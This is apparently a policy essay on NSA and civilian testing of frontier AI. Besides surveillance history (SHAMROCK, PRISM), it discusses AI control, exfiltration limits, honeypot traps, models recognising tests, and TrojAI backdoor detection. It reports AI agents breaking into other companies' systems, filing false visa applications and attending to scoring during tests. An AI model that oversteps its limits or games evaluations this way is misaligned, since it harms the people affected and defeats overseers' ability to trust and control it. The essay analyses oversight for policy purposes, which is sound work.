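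Trump's June 5 memorandum provides the best argument that the agencies' job already includes dealing with misalignment. It requires the systems that agencies adopt to be steerable and controllable. Steerability, or shaping a model towards given objectives, is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability is close to what they call AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include unintentional failures and technical malfunctions, and robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was designed for, where misalignment often shows up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI office, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability".

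The NSA's phrase for AI security, keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", is also broad enough to include work on misalignment, so an official who wanted to study it could find the authority. But these definitions apply to what the government buys and protects, and steerability doesn't depend on whose objectives a model serves. A model that never refused an order would be highly steerable, but some of the people most worried about AI would call it unsafe.

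### What catching spies has in common with controlling AI

Some defenses against thieves work just as well against a model trying to copy itself out. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second, for example, would delay either a thief or the model by about three months, and the agencies know a great deal about making such limits hard to bypass.

The same line still carries almost 11 gigabytes a day. An agent needs a tiny fraction of that to break into a website or send a false tip to the police. A company can prevent this by cutting the model off from the internet, which is sensible while testing a dangerous model, but an agent that books flights for customers needs internet access. Defenses built to keep weights from leaving would therefore have done little to stop the visa applications.

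Counterintelligence officers also have long experience with people who pretend to be loyal. They assume that a trusted colleague may be deceiving them, restrict what each person can see, and set traps. One old trap is to give each suspect a slightly different version of a document and see which version reaches the enemy. AI researchers do something similar when they leave a password where a model will find it and watch whether the model uses it. Officers who know how suspects notice traps could help researchers build better ones.

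Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of spotting deception. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. In 1987 a Cuban defector revealed that nearly all the agents the CIA thought it had recruited in Cuba were working for Havana. Investigators caught Ames partly by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but an AI model has no bank account or handler to investigate.

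AI developers can test a model in ways that counterintelligence officers cannot test a person. They can put it in exactly the same situation thousands of times, change one detail, and record every step it takes. If a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. That holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test may not. Intelligence officers would readily understand this problem, but people who study models are more likely to find ways to solve it.

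### Research the agencies pay for

The intelligence community has funded some research that bears on misalignment. The ODNI's research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), began a program called TrojAI in 2019. Competing teams received large batches of AI models and had to identify which ones contained a hidden trigger. In an early round, a small pattern on a road sign could make a model misread the sign. Later rounds included language models. NIST ran the tests, published the scores and released the models for others to study.

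TrojAI began with a security problem, triggers that someone plants in a model. But a method for detecting models that behave well until a particular moment would also be valuable if a model learned to do this by itself during training. The method would probably need changes, because a planted trigger is usually simple and the cue for a model's own deception might not be. IARPA later started BENGAL, a program on the weaknesses of language models, including their tendency to state falsehoods, so that analysts could use them safely.

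Other government research comes closer to alignment, but the administration did not assign it to an intelligence agency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on AI control and on understanding how models work inside. The NSA may do more in secret, since much of the intelligence budget is classified. Such work might benefit the NSA's own systems, but alignment researchers at AI companies would learn nothing from it unless the agency told them.

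TrojAI also weakens the second premise, because it shows that intelligence agencies can fund research whose results are public. The work was easy to publish because it used models built for the research, but a study of how GPT-6 or Mythos deceives its testers would involve a company's secrets as well as the government's.

### Results that nobody can check

Suppose the NSA tested a new model and announced that it had found no sign of deception. If the testers ran 30 trials, a model that deceives people one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of passing. If they ran 3,000, a model that deceives people one time in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance. Across a million tasks a day, the first model would deceive someone 100,000 times and the second 1,000 times. Anyone who didn't know the number of trials couldn't tell which of these dangers the NSA had largely ruled out.

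A test score isn't enough when the model is an agent. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Without the full record of its steps, he said, a tester could miss a serious mistake along the way. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, a score would have shown how well the agents did on the hacking test, but METR needed their messages to learn that they were interested in the scoring.

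Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed public hacking tests could give attackers a guide for improving their own systems, which is a good reason to classify them. That reason is much weaker for misalignment tests, because an account of how a model cheated its testers would give attackers little help. Researchers also have a reason to keep some test questions private, since published questions can end up in training data and teach a model to recognise the test. They can still publish the method, the number of trials and the results.

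Secret research can also get proper scrutiny. Nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, two rival national laboratories, have long reviewed each other's classified work. The NSA could arrange something similar for its AI tests, but it would need a second group of cleared experts, and many alignment researchers are foreigners who can't get clearances. The history of the DES encryption standard suggests how slowly knowledge can spread without such review. Outside researchers published differential cryptanalysis some 16 years after IBM's designers knew of it. A similar delay would make a discovery about deceptive AI almost worthless.

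Civilian testers have usually disclosed more. CAISI published how it compared DeepSeek's model with American ones, including the scores, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes papers on how well models can hack, though neither discloses everything. By the spring, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and some on versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings.

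In June, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models for the government. In July it did publish an assessment with the British institute, but of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. In November AP reported that CAISI, now officially CAISSI after "Super Intelligence" was added to its name, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its $10 million budget was about an eighth of the British institute's.

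Officials had also asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information had reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there. An official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more money and influence.

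This episode complicates the second premise, because the people who silenced the civilian testers worked at the White House. Putting tests in a civilian agency doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish them. Still, officials had to order CAISI to stop, whereas the NSA's test was classified from the start. OpenAI and other companies had also come to depend on CAISI and argued for preserving it.

### The closed talks of August 2026

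The White House announced on August 3 that the testing framework was complete. The next day its staff went through it with companies including Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner".

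Trump had classified the hacking tests but not the framework around them. A White House official defended withholding the framework, arguing that the administration needn't share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Much of the industry also did not know the thresholds or the list of models (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), and on September 10 the White House had still not released the document (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Tucker reported that the big technology companies in the talks were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

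The terms are known only from anonymous sources, who said that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. These are good precautions against theft, and an alignment researcher would welcome the logs. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, instead of early versions.

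A review in the last 30 days before release would suit an official who wants to know what attackers could do with the finished product. It is a poor way to catch the failures of 2026, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems earlier, while their developers were testing them. Someone looking for misalignment would want access earlier and permission to keep looking after release. They would also want to tell other companies what they found, since the same training methods may produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

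OpenAI asked the administration that week to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing. Five Democratic senators wanted Congress to make testing of the most advanced models permanent, and objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". Both requests were more about who runs the tests and how predictable the testing is than about misalignment.

### Warnings that would slow the race

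Trump ended the first section of his June 5 memorandum by promising a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Clayton took the same line on September 30, when he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that it made no sense to back away while other countries pressed on, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A summer of break-ins by AI agents had not persuaded him that the country needed to stop, though something worse might have.

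Intelligence agencies have given way to this sort of pressure before. In 1967 CIA analyst Sam Adams estimated that there were about 600,000 communist fighters and supporters in South Vietnam, roughly twice the military's count. Commanders in Saigon feared that a higher number would contradict their reports of progress. The CIA's leaders accepted a joint estimate that left out the part-time militia and kept the total under 300,000. The communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across the country, about two months later.

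In one counterexample, the agencies published a judgement in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, which undercut President Bush's case for pressure on Iran. They had analysts whose job was to reach a joint view, and once the judgement was public, officials couldn't quietly drop it. A warning that a model was deceiving its testers would be less likely to be overlooked under similar conditions. It could easily be overlooked if it stayed in a classified file that only people responsible for staying ahead of China could read.

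The pressure to race also exists outside intelligence agencies. David Sacks warned in June that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment no matter who ran it. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, exists partly to promote American business, and the companies themselves are racing one another. Moving the tests out of the NSA would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the tester would be free of the rivalry with foreign states that is central to the NSA's work but would still answer to a president who wants to be first.

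The government has also stopped American AI over a security danger, when its export-control order in June shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Officials can evidently tolerate a delay, at least when the danger is that the wrong person might use a model. They have issued no comparable order over a model's own behaviour, and such an order would be the best evidence against the third premise.

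Clayton defends combining speed and safety by pointing to aviation, where the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both jobs in 1958. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board, Congress rewrote the agency's mandate to put safety first. His example suggests that one body can do both jobs for a long time, but also that legislators came to regret the arrangement.

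### Clayton's plans for incident reporting

Clayton said on October 17 that one of the task force's main priorities was to settle how AI companies report incidents and how the government and the industry respond. He wants a process quick and thorough enough for companies and federal agencies to spot possible harm and deal with it together. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory.

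In its own statement, the force calls reporting and repairing harm a national security duty and warns that officials will not tolerate late reports or weak repairs. Companies must also cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. But the force announced no penalties and no way to check whether companies comply. It can recommend a law to Trump, but only Congress can pass one.

A duty to report begins only when a company notices an incident. Anthropic's agents filed their first visa application in May, and the company found the incidents in late September, according to RMF24. A rule requiring a report within a day would have made no difference during those four months, but a rule about monitoring agents might have. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised controls of that kind.

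What a report contains matters as much as how quickly it arrives. The State Department needs to know which applications were false and how to block more of them. A researcher studying why an agent filed them needs to know what task it had, which tools it could use, what it was trained on and every step it took. Companies will be reluctant to give such details to a task force that is also deciding how to regulate them, and they may fear lawsuits if the details become public.

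It is also unclear who would receive the reports. If they went to the ODNI, officials might classify them by habit, or sort them by whether a foreign power was involved and neglect those where none was. Clayton's demand that Anthropic be open with the public suggests officials might favor disclosure, though the administration has kept its own testing framework secret. An intelligence agency should see any report that might involve a foreign attack, and a company often can't tell at first whether a report does.

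Aviation, which Clayton uses as a comparison, offers a model for the other reports. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send accounts of their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts. The FAA generally won't penalise pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days.

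## What an alliance with spy agencies costs in public trust

An AI company that accepts help from the NSA may lose some public trust, even if the agency only helps it prevent theft. Pilots tell NASA about their mistakes because they trust it to remove their names. AI companies need similar trust from people who can't see how the companies work, including users who type medical worries into chatbots, engineers deciding where to work, and foreign officials deciding whether to believe a company's safety tests.

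Much of the suspicion goes back to two programs in which the NSA obtained private messages from American companies. The first ran in secret for thirty years and was probably illegal. The second was legal, and its exposure in 2013 let researchers measure how people react.

### SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors had access to every telegram entering or leaving the United States. In August 1945 the Army wanted to go on reading foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for access. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), a report by the Senate's Church Committee, describes the talks from Army records. ITT refused. Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's men went back to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company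 to hold out. ITT then gave in on a similar condition, and so did RCA.

The companies' lawyers all advised against it. A 1934 law forbade anyone who handled a telegram to disclose its contents, and the executives also worried that the telegraph workers' union would find out and report them. Investigators found no record that the Attorney General approved in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by October. Two years later the companies demanded new assurances. Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised that they wouldn't be prosecuted, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. His office then tried to get Congress to change the law quietly, but gave up when that would have required a debate on the Senate floor. The companies got one more set of assurances in 1949 and apparently never asked again.

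The NSA inherited the program, codenamed SHAMROCK, in 1952 and ran it until May 1975. At first its staff sorted the telegrams by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s two of the companies switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and search electronically for names. By then other agencies were giving the NSA "watch lists" of people whose messages they wanted, and from 1967 these included Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. The lists held the names of 600 citizens in 1973, according to *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999). In the program's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

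The companies knew they were handing over their customers' telegrams. They didn't know the NSA was picking out Americans' messages, because the agency never told them and nobody asked. None took payment. Snider, who investigated SHAMROCK for the committee, thought they had acted out of patriotism, and he wanted to keep their names out of the report. The senators published the names over President Ford's objection, and customers sued.

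No court ever settled whether the program broke the law. The Church Committee thought taking Americans' telegrams without a warrant appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment. The NSA's general counsel claimed the amendment didn't apply to foreign intelligence work. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

The NSA's account of SHAMROCK also changed under questioning. The official who first briefed Snider said that, in practice, nobody looked at Americans' telegrams. A retired deputy director then told him that the agency had used some Americans' names to select messages. In March 1976, four months after the senators made the program public, the NSA produced a file containing the Army's records of the 1945 talks.

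The AI partnerships that Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary, as SHAMROCK was, and the companies negotiate them out of public view. Officials want to test networks and share threat reports, which is far less intrusive than copying telegrams. But SHAMROCK also began with a narrow purpose, and expanded to cover antiwar protesters without anyone at the companies agreeing to it.

### PRISM

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published NSA slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides described a program called PRISM, which collected users' communications from nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide described collection directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied.

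Later official accounts mostly support the companies. PRISM collected data under Section 702, so the companies were handing over particular targets' messages under orders they had to keep secret. Most of their customers learned about the orders from a leak.

That October, the *Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were also tapping the private cables that linked Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Google's executives said they were outraged, and the company hurried to encrypt those links. Google had been answering the government's legal demands while the same government was also taking its data from the cables. An AI company with data centers overseas might therefore doubt whether the NSA's security staff would tell it everything the agency was doing, even under an agreement.

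### What readers and searchers did after 2013

The legal scholar Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether news about PRISM changed what people read on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all, and compared the level and trend before and after the news broke in June 2013.

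Views dropped immediately by more than 30 percent. Two wars in Gaza had sent large numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney also ran the analysis without it, which reduced the drop to just under 25 percent. Monthly views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 41,000 each month before June 2013, but afterwards they fell by about 26,000 each month.

Some of the drop probably had nothing to do with the NSA. By Penney's figures, total traffic to English Wikipedia fell by about 15 percent at the same time. If an ordinary article went from 100 views to 85 while one about terrorism went from 100 to 76, the terrorism article ended up with only about a tenth fewer views than the ordinary one. The later trend is harder to explain this way, because total traffic started growing again while reading about terrorism kept declining. Penney couldn't tell which countries the readers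 were in or whether they had found the same information elsewhere. He also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid such topics if they knew the government was watching, and the average answer was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people evidently don't expect to change what they read, but enough may do so to affect the totals.

Google search data also support this. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the leak. Nearly 6,000 people had rated how embarrassing or risky the terms were. Tucker said in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that American searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 5 percent. Vice quoted a smaller overall fall of about 2.2 percentage points.

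In ten of America's main trading partners, people also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". Intelligence agencies are unlikely to care who has an eating disorder, so these users were apparently reacting to the idea of being watched at all. For chatbots, this is the more worrying result, because people ask them such personal questions.

Some groups have reacted more strongly. The Brennan Center lists journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims among those who substantially changed how they worked and lived because of surveillance. In a 2013 survey of about 520 American writers by PEN, a writers' organization, 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject. Writers who were angry about the NSA may have been more likely to answer, and people's reports of their own caution are weaker evidence than counts of page views.

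### Lost business and European courts

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in business over three years. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, thought the losses could reach $180 billion.

Some customers turned away from American companies after Snowden's leaks. Brazil bought fighter jets from Sweden's Saab instead of Boeing, in a deal worth about $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official blamed the NSA. Germany's interior ministry dropped Verizon as a supplier. But Amazon's cloud sales grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Sales might have grown faster without the leaks, so these figures can't disprove a loss. They do show that most customers accepted the risk in exchange for a good service.

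In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that thousands of companies used to send Europeans' data to the United States. The case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook after reading about the NSA's PRISM program. Safe Harbor's replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted until July 2020, when the court ruled that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and left Europeans without an adequate way to challenge it. The court still allowed companies to send data under standard contracts, but only if those contracts protected the data in practice. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending data under contracts that did not meet this standard.

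A third agreement has been in force since July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. European officials had approved it partly because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would oversee the agencies, but Trump has since left that board with one member. An American AI company that relies on the agreement to bring European users' conversations to its servers could lose that right because of what the intelligence agencies do, even if its own conduct is good.

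### Users and staff of AI companies

AI companies learn about harmful behaviour partly from what users tell their chatbots. If people hold back or leave, the companies see less of what their models do.

OpenAI has had two warnings about how users might react to ties with spy agencies. When General Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined its board in 2024, Snowden told the public never to trust the company. Then on February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The jump was from a low base, and one day's figures don't show how many users came back. The deal was also about military use, and users might have been much less angry about an NSA team checking the company's network for weak points.

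Google's experience also makes the telegraph executives' fear of their own staff in 1945 look reasonable. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on drone video for the Pentagon's Maven program, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

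Staff objected again in 2026. As Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to insist on the same two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement. They were protesting weapons and spying, and no similar protest against help from the AI Security Center has become public. Still, if the details of that help are classified, a company can't easily show its researchers that it is separate from weapons and spying. Alignment researchers are scarce, so losing even a few could slow the work that a partnership was supposed to protect.

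### Foreign governments asked to trust American tests

Foreign officials have more reason for doubt than most users because they are legitimate targets of the NSA. In October 2013, Germany learned that the agency had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. She complained that spying among friends was unacceptable, but German intelligence kept working with the Americans.

An ally can still refuse to accept American evidence. Suppose the NSA tests a new model and tells the German government that it's safe for hospitals. German officials would have to trust the result without proof, though the agency might prefer them to run a model it understands well. American officials have warned allies that Chinese law can require Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, to help China's spies, whatever the company promises. A German official could make much the same point about an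 American AI company and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Distrust of intelligence agencies matters most for any agreement to slow AI development. China's government would have little reason to believe the NSA if it reported, even truthfully, that an American company had stopped training a model. U.S. agencies may therefore be nearly useless for proving American compliance to other governments, even if they are excellent at discovering what other countries are doing.

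### A spy chief in charge of AI policy

Trump put Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, in charge of AI policy, and Clayton's task force also deals with public interest groups, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), an NPR report. A privacy group complaining about a chatbot may therefore end up talking to one of the two officials who certify surveillance under Section 702.

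Early reactions to the appointment of Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, as AI czar were mixed. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, presented it on the conservative site Townhall as a way to safeguard the country's interests in AI. NPR's reporters said it was unclear what the appointment meant for the industry. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) pointed out that Clayton, a longtime Wall Street lawyer, has no background in technology. Clayton's own remarks, such as calling AI a "national security issue" on CNBC in September, may shape opinion more than his title.

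Distrust of a single official can weaken support for an agency's legal powers. In June Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no experience in national security, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Michigan Public's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence* (2026) reports that Democrats feared someone in his position might use secret intelligence against the president's rivals. A bipartisan deal to renew Section 702 collapsed. Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026) reports that the House rejected an extension by 218 votes to 198 on the morning of June 11. Trump nominated Clayton for the permanent job later that day, and the law lapsed the next day. Senator Warner called Clayton "very qualified", but Congress did not revive the deal.

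### The public and the case for the agencies

Despite this history, the Pew Research Center found that a little over half of Americans had a favourable opinion of the NSA in late 2013, soon after the leaks, and about the same share did in early 2015. But people can like an agency and object to its methods. In polls by the Associated Press and the polling center NORC, the share of Americans who favoured reading foreigners' emails without a warrant to counter threats fell from 47 percent in 2011 to 27 percent in 2021.

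Many Americans also distrust AI companies. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. These figures are too close to show which is trusted more, and Pew asked about the government in general, so trust in the NSA might be higher or lower. When Gallup asked that year who should test AI for safety, 72 percent chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies. The NSA's approval would probably convince fewer people than a test by independent experts.

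Defenders of the agencies can also say that the worst precedent dates from a time with almost no rules. Before 1975 the NSA had never answered to an oversight committee in Congress. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, wrote in 1999 that the investigation had led the agency to adopt strict rules. Companies kept cooperating, but now they involved lawyers and put agreements in writing. This history is good evidence that exposure doesn't permanently destroy a partnership, but weaker evidence that oversight preserves trust, because PRISM shocked people when they found out about it even though it was backed by a law, a court and two congressional committees.

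Companies must also weigh how a theft would affect their reputations. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, and reporters then discovered that its developer had turned down the NSA's help to avoid upsetting customers, few people would defend that decision. Customers mostly forgave the companies that obeyed secret orders in 2013, but they might be slower to forgive one that had lost a model it couldn't recover.

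## Ways to structure the partnership

How much trust a company loses by working with an intelligence agency depends partly on who in the government sees its model and what they may do with what they learn. The government can keep the officials who protect companies separate from those who spy. It can also give companies a civilian office as their point of contact and have the intelligence agencies work through it. If it does neither, a company can still write limits into its agreement with the agency.

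### Separating protection from spying

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama asked five outsiders to review American surveillance, among them Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In December 2013 they recommended taking the Information Assurance Directorate, which protected the government's secret communications, out of the NSA and making it a separate agency within the Defense Department. They worried that NSA hackers who had found a way into a product would resist repairing it, and that managers would notice successful break-ins more readily than successful defense. Experts had also told the group that they no longer believed the NSA was committed to defense. The group accepted that people learn to defend systems by attacking them, but thought the two staffs could work together from separate agencies.

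Obama did not adopt the proposal, and in 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, did the opposite by merging the directorate with the agency's spying arm in a single Directorate of Operations. He argued that the two sides could share skills and information faster. But the merger meant that outsiders lost the one large part of the NSA devoted entirely to defense. In October 2019 General Nakasone partly reversed it by opening a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head, Anne Neuberger. Within four months she publicly announced the Windows 10 certificate flaw, and the directorate later set up the collaboration center that houses the AI Security Center. NSA (2025) describes the AI center as a "gateway" for outsiders who want to work with the agency on weaknesses in AI systems.

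Companies are probably better off with this arrangement than with the one Rogers left. But the NSA has never published figures that would confirm this, such as the share of flaws it reported to the makers of the affected products before and after each change. The agency's heads of defense and signals intelligence also still answer to the same director.

Britain kept intelligence gathering and cyber defence in one agency but gave the defenders a separate identity. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016, with its own chief executive and offices in central London, far from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. The centre publishes advice, runs free services and helps victims of hacking, and its staff can draw on GCHQ's intelligence. It helped with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, so many organisations are willing to ask a branch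 of a spy agency for help, though nobody knows how many others decided not to.

The British also gave defenders more say over software flaws. Under the process GCHQ published in 2018, officials report flaws by default, and an NCSC official usually chairs the board that considers exceptions. In 2023 the NCSC promised not to pass what a hacked organisation tells it in confidence to the data protection regulator without asking the organisation first. Clayton could make AI companies a similar promise about his work on security and on new rules.

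These assurances are mostly policy rather than law. A 2008 British law lets GCHQ use information it obtained for one of its functions in any of the others, so a company that shows its network to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, is relying on the restraint of the people it deals with. Britain also tests the behaviour of AI models mainly at the AI Security Institute, which is part of a civilian department.

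### A civilian office in front

In the United States, the obvious civilian office is the Commerce Department's CAISI. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The same day, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposed a voluntary system built around CAISI. Companies would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before release. If tests showed a danger to, say, local governments, CAISI would warn CISA, which could use an emergency fund to help them prepare. CISA would handle information about the model as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws. The proposal gave the NSA no role.

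Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. White House officials told CAISI, which is part of NIST, to take down its May announcement, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. Under the June 2 order, the NSA Director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and NIST is only consulted on the design of the tests. Some officials complained that the order had set up a new group to do CAISI's work.

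The NSA and CAISI now overlap on hacking but differ on most other things. The NSA runs the classified hacking benchmark and supplies intelligence about foreign attackers. CAISI tests models for a wider range of national security risks and writes guidance for industry. A company can refuse to give its model to either body. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that it can't refuse the NSA's label, and it has no right to see the assessment behind that label. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, CBS News reported.

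CAISI has far fewer resources than the NSA. Its director lost the job within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the center has too few staff and too little computing power for rigorous testing (ABC 17 News). The NSA's budget is secret, but documents leaked in 2013 put it at about $10.8 billion, roughly a thousand times CAISI's $10 million. Most of that pays for spying, and the AI Security Center's share is unknown. Still, a civilian office this small would have to rely on the NSA for staff and information. NIST was similarly dependent when it trusted the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG.

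CAISI is also not fully separate from the NSA. It convenes a task force called TRAINS, whose members from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and the NSA has been a member since 2024. A company that chooses CAISI to avoid the NSA may want to ask which agencies will take part in its evaluation.

On October 16 the two bodies and CISA published joint guidance on AI agents that misbehave during training and testing. The guidance is the best evidence so far that the NSA can work publicly on a danger that doesn't come from a foreign enemy. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the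 target.

The agencies advise developers to:

- let agents reach only approved parts of the network;
- plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed;
- keep the weights and the test environment for investigators;
- share details of incidents and near misses with both CAISI and the AI Security Center.

The practices are voluntary, and most are about containing an agent. They would help a company catch an agent that had broken out, but they don't cover how to train one that wouldn't try to break out. Because the agencies want reports to go to both centers, the NSA would hear about incidents even from companies that would prefer to deal only with civilians.

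Some proposals would strengthen the civilian side. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's standards. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from AI companies. But they would be a less convincing check on the NSA than on the companies, because their money would come from the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of.

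### Limits in the agreement itself

A company that wants the NSA's help now can negotiate its own terms. Trump's June 2 order leaves room for this, since officials must accept limits on how they use and disclose a model they receive early. But the order gives nobody rights that a court could enforce (White House), so the company needs a contract. No security agreement between the NSA and an AI company has become public. Other agreements and laws contain most of the terms the company would want, and one it should avoid.

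The standard cybersecurity clause in Pentagon contracts contains a term to avoid. When a supplier reports a break-in, the term lets the department pass on information from that supplier "for national security purposes", which is broad enough to include spying. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon may already have accepted it.

Congress wrote much tighter language in 2002 for companies that tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Officials can't release qualifying information under the Freedom of Information Act or use it directly in a civil suit against the company. Without the company's written consent, they also can't use it for unrelated purposes, apart from a few exceptions such as criminal investigations. The protection doesn't cover a report made straight to the NSA, but a company could copy the wording into its contract. The 2015 law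 on sharing threat information required limits on how long agencies may keep what they receive. An AI company needs a similar limit on copies of its model, because the NSA also wants to use such models in its own work, so the contract should say when the agency will delete its test copy.

A duty to report flaws is harder to find. The government's process for handling flaws lets private agreements restrict disclosure, but a company could instead use its agreement to require the NSA to report any flaw in the company's systems within, say, seven days of finding it, and to keep the flaw from the agency's hackers until it is fixed.

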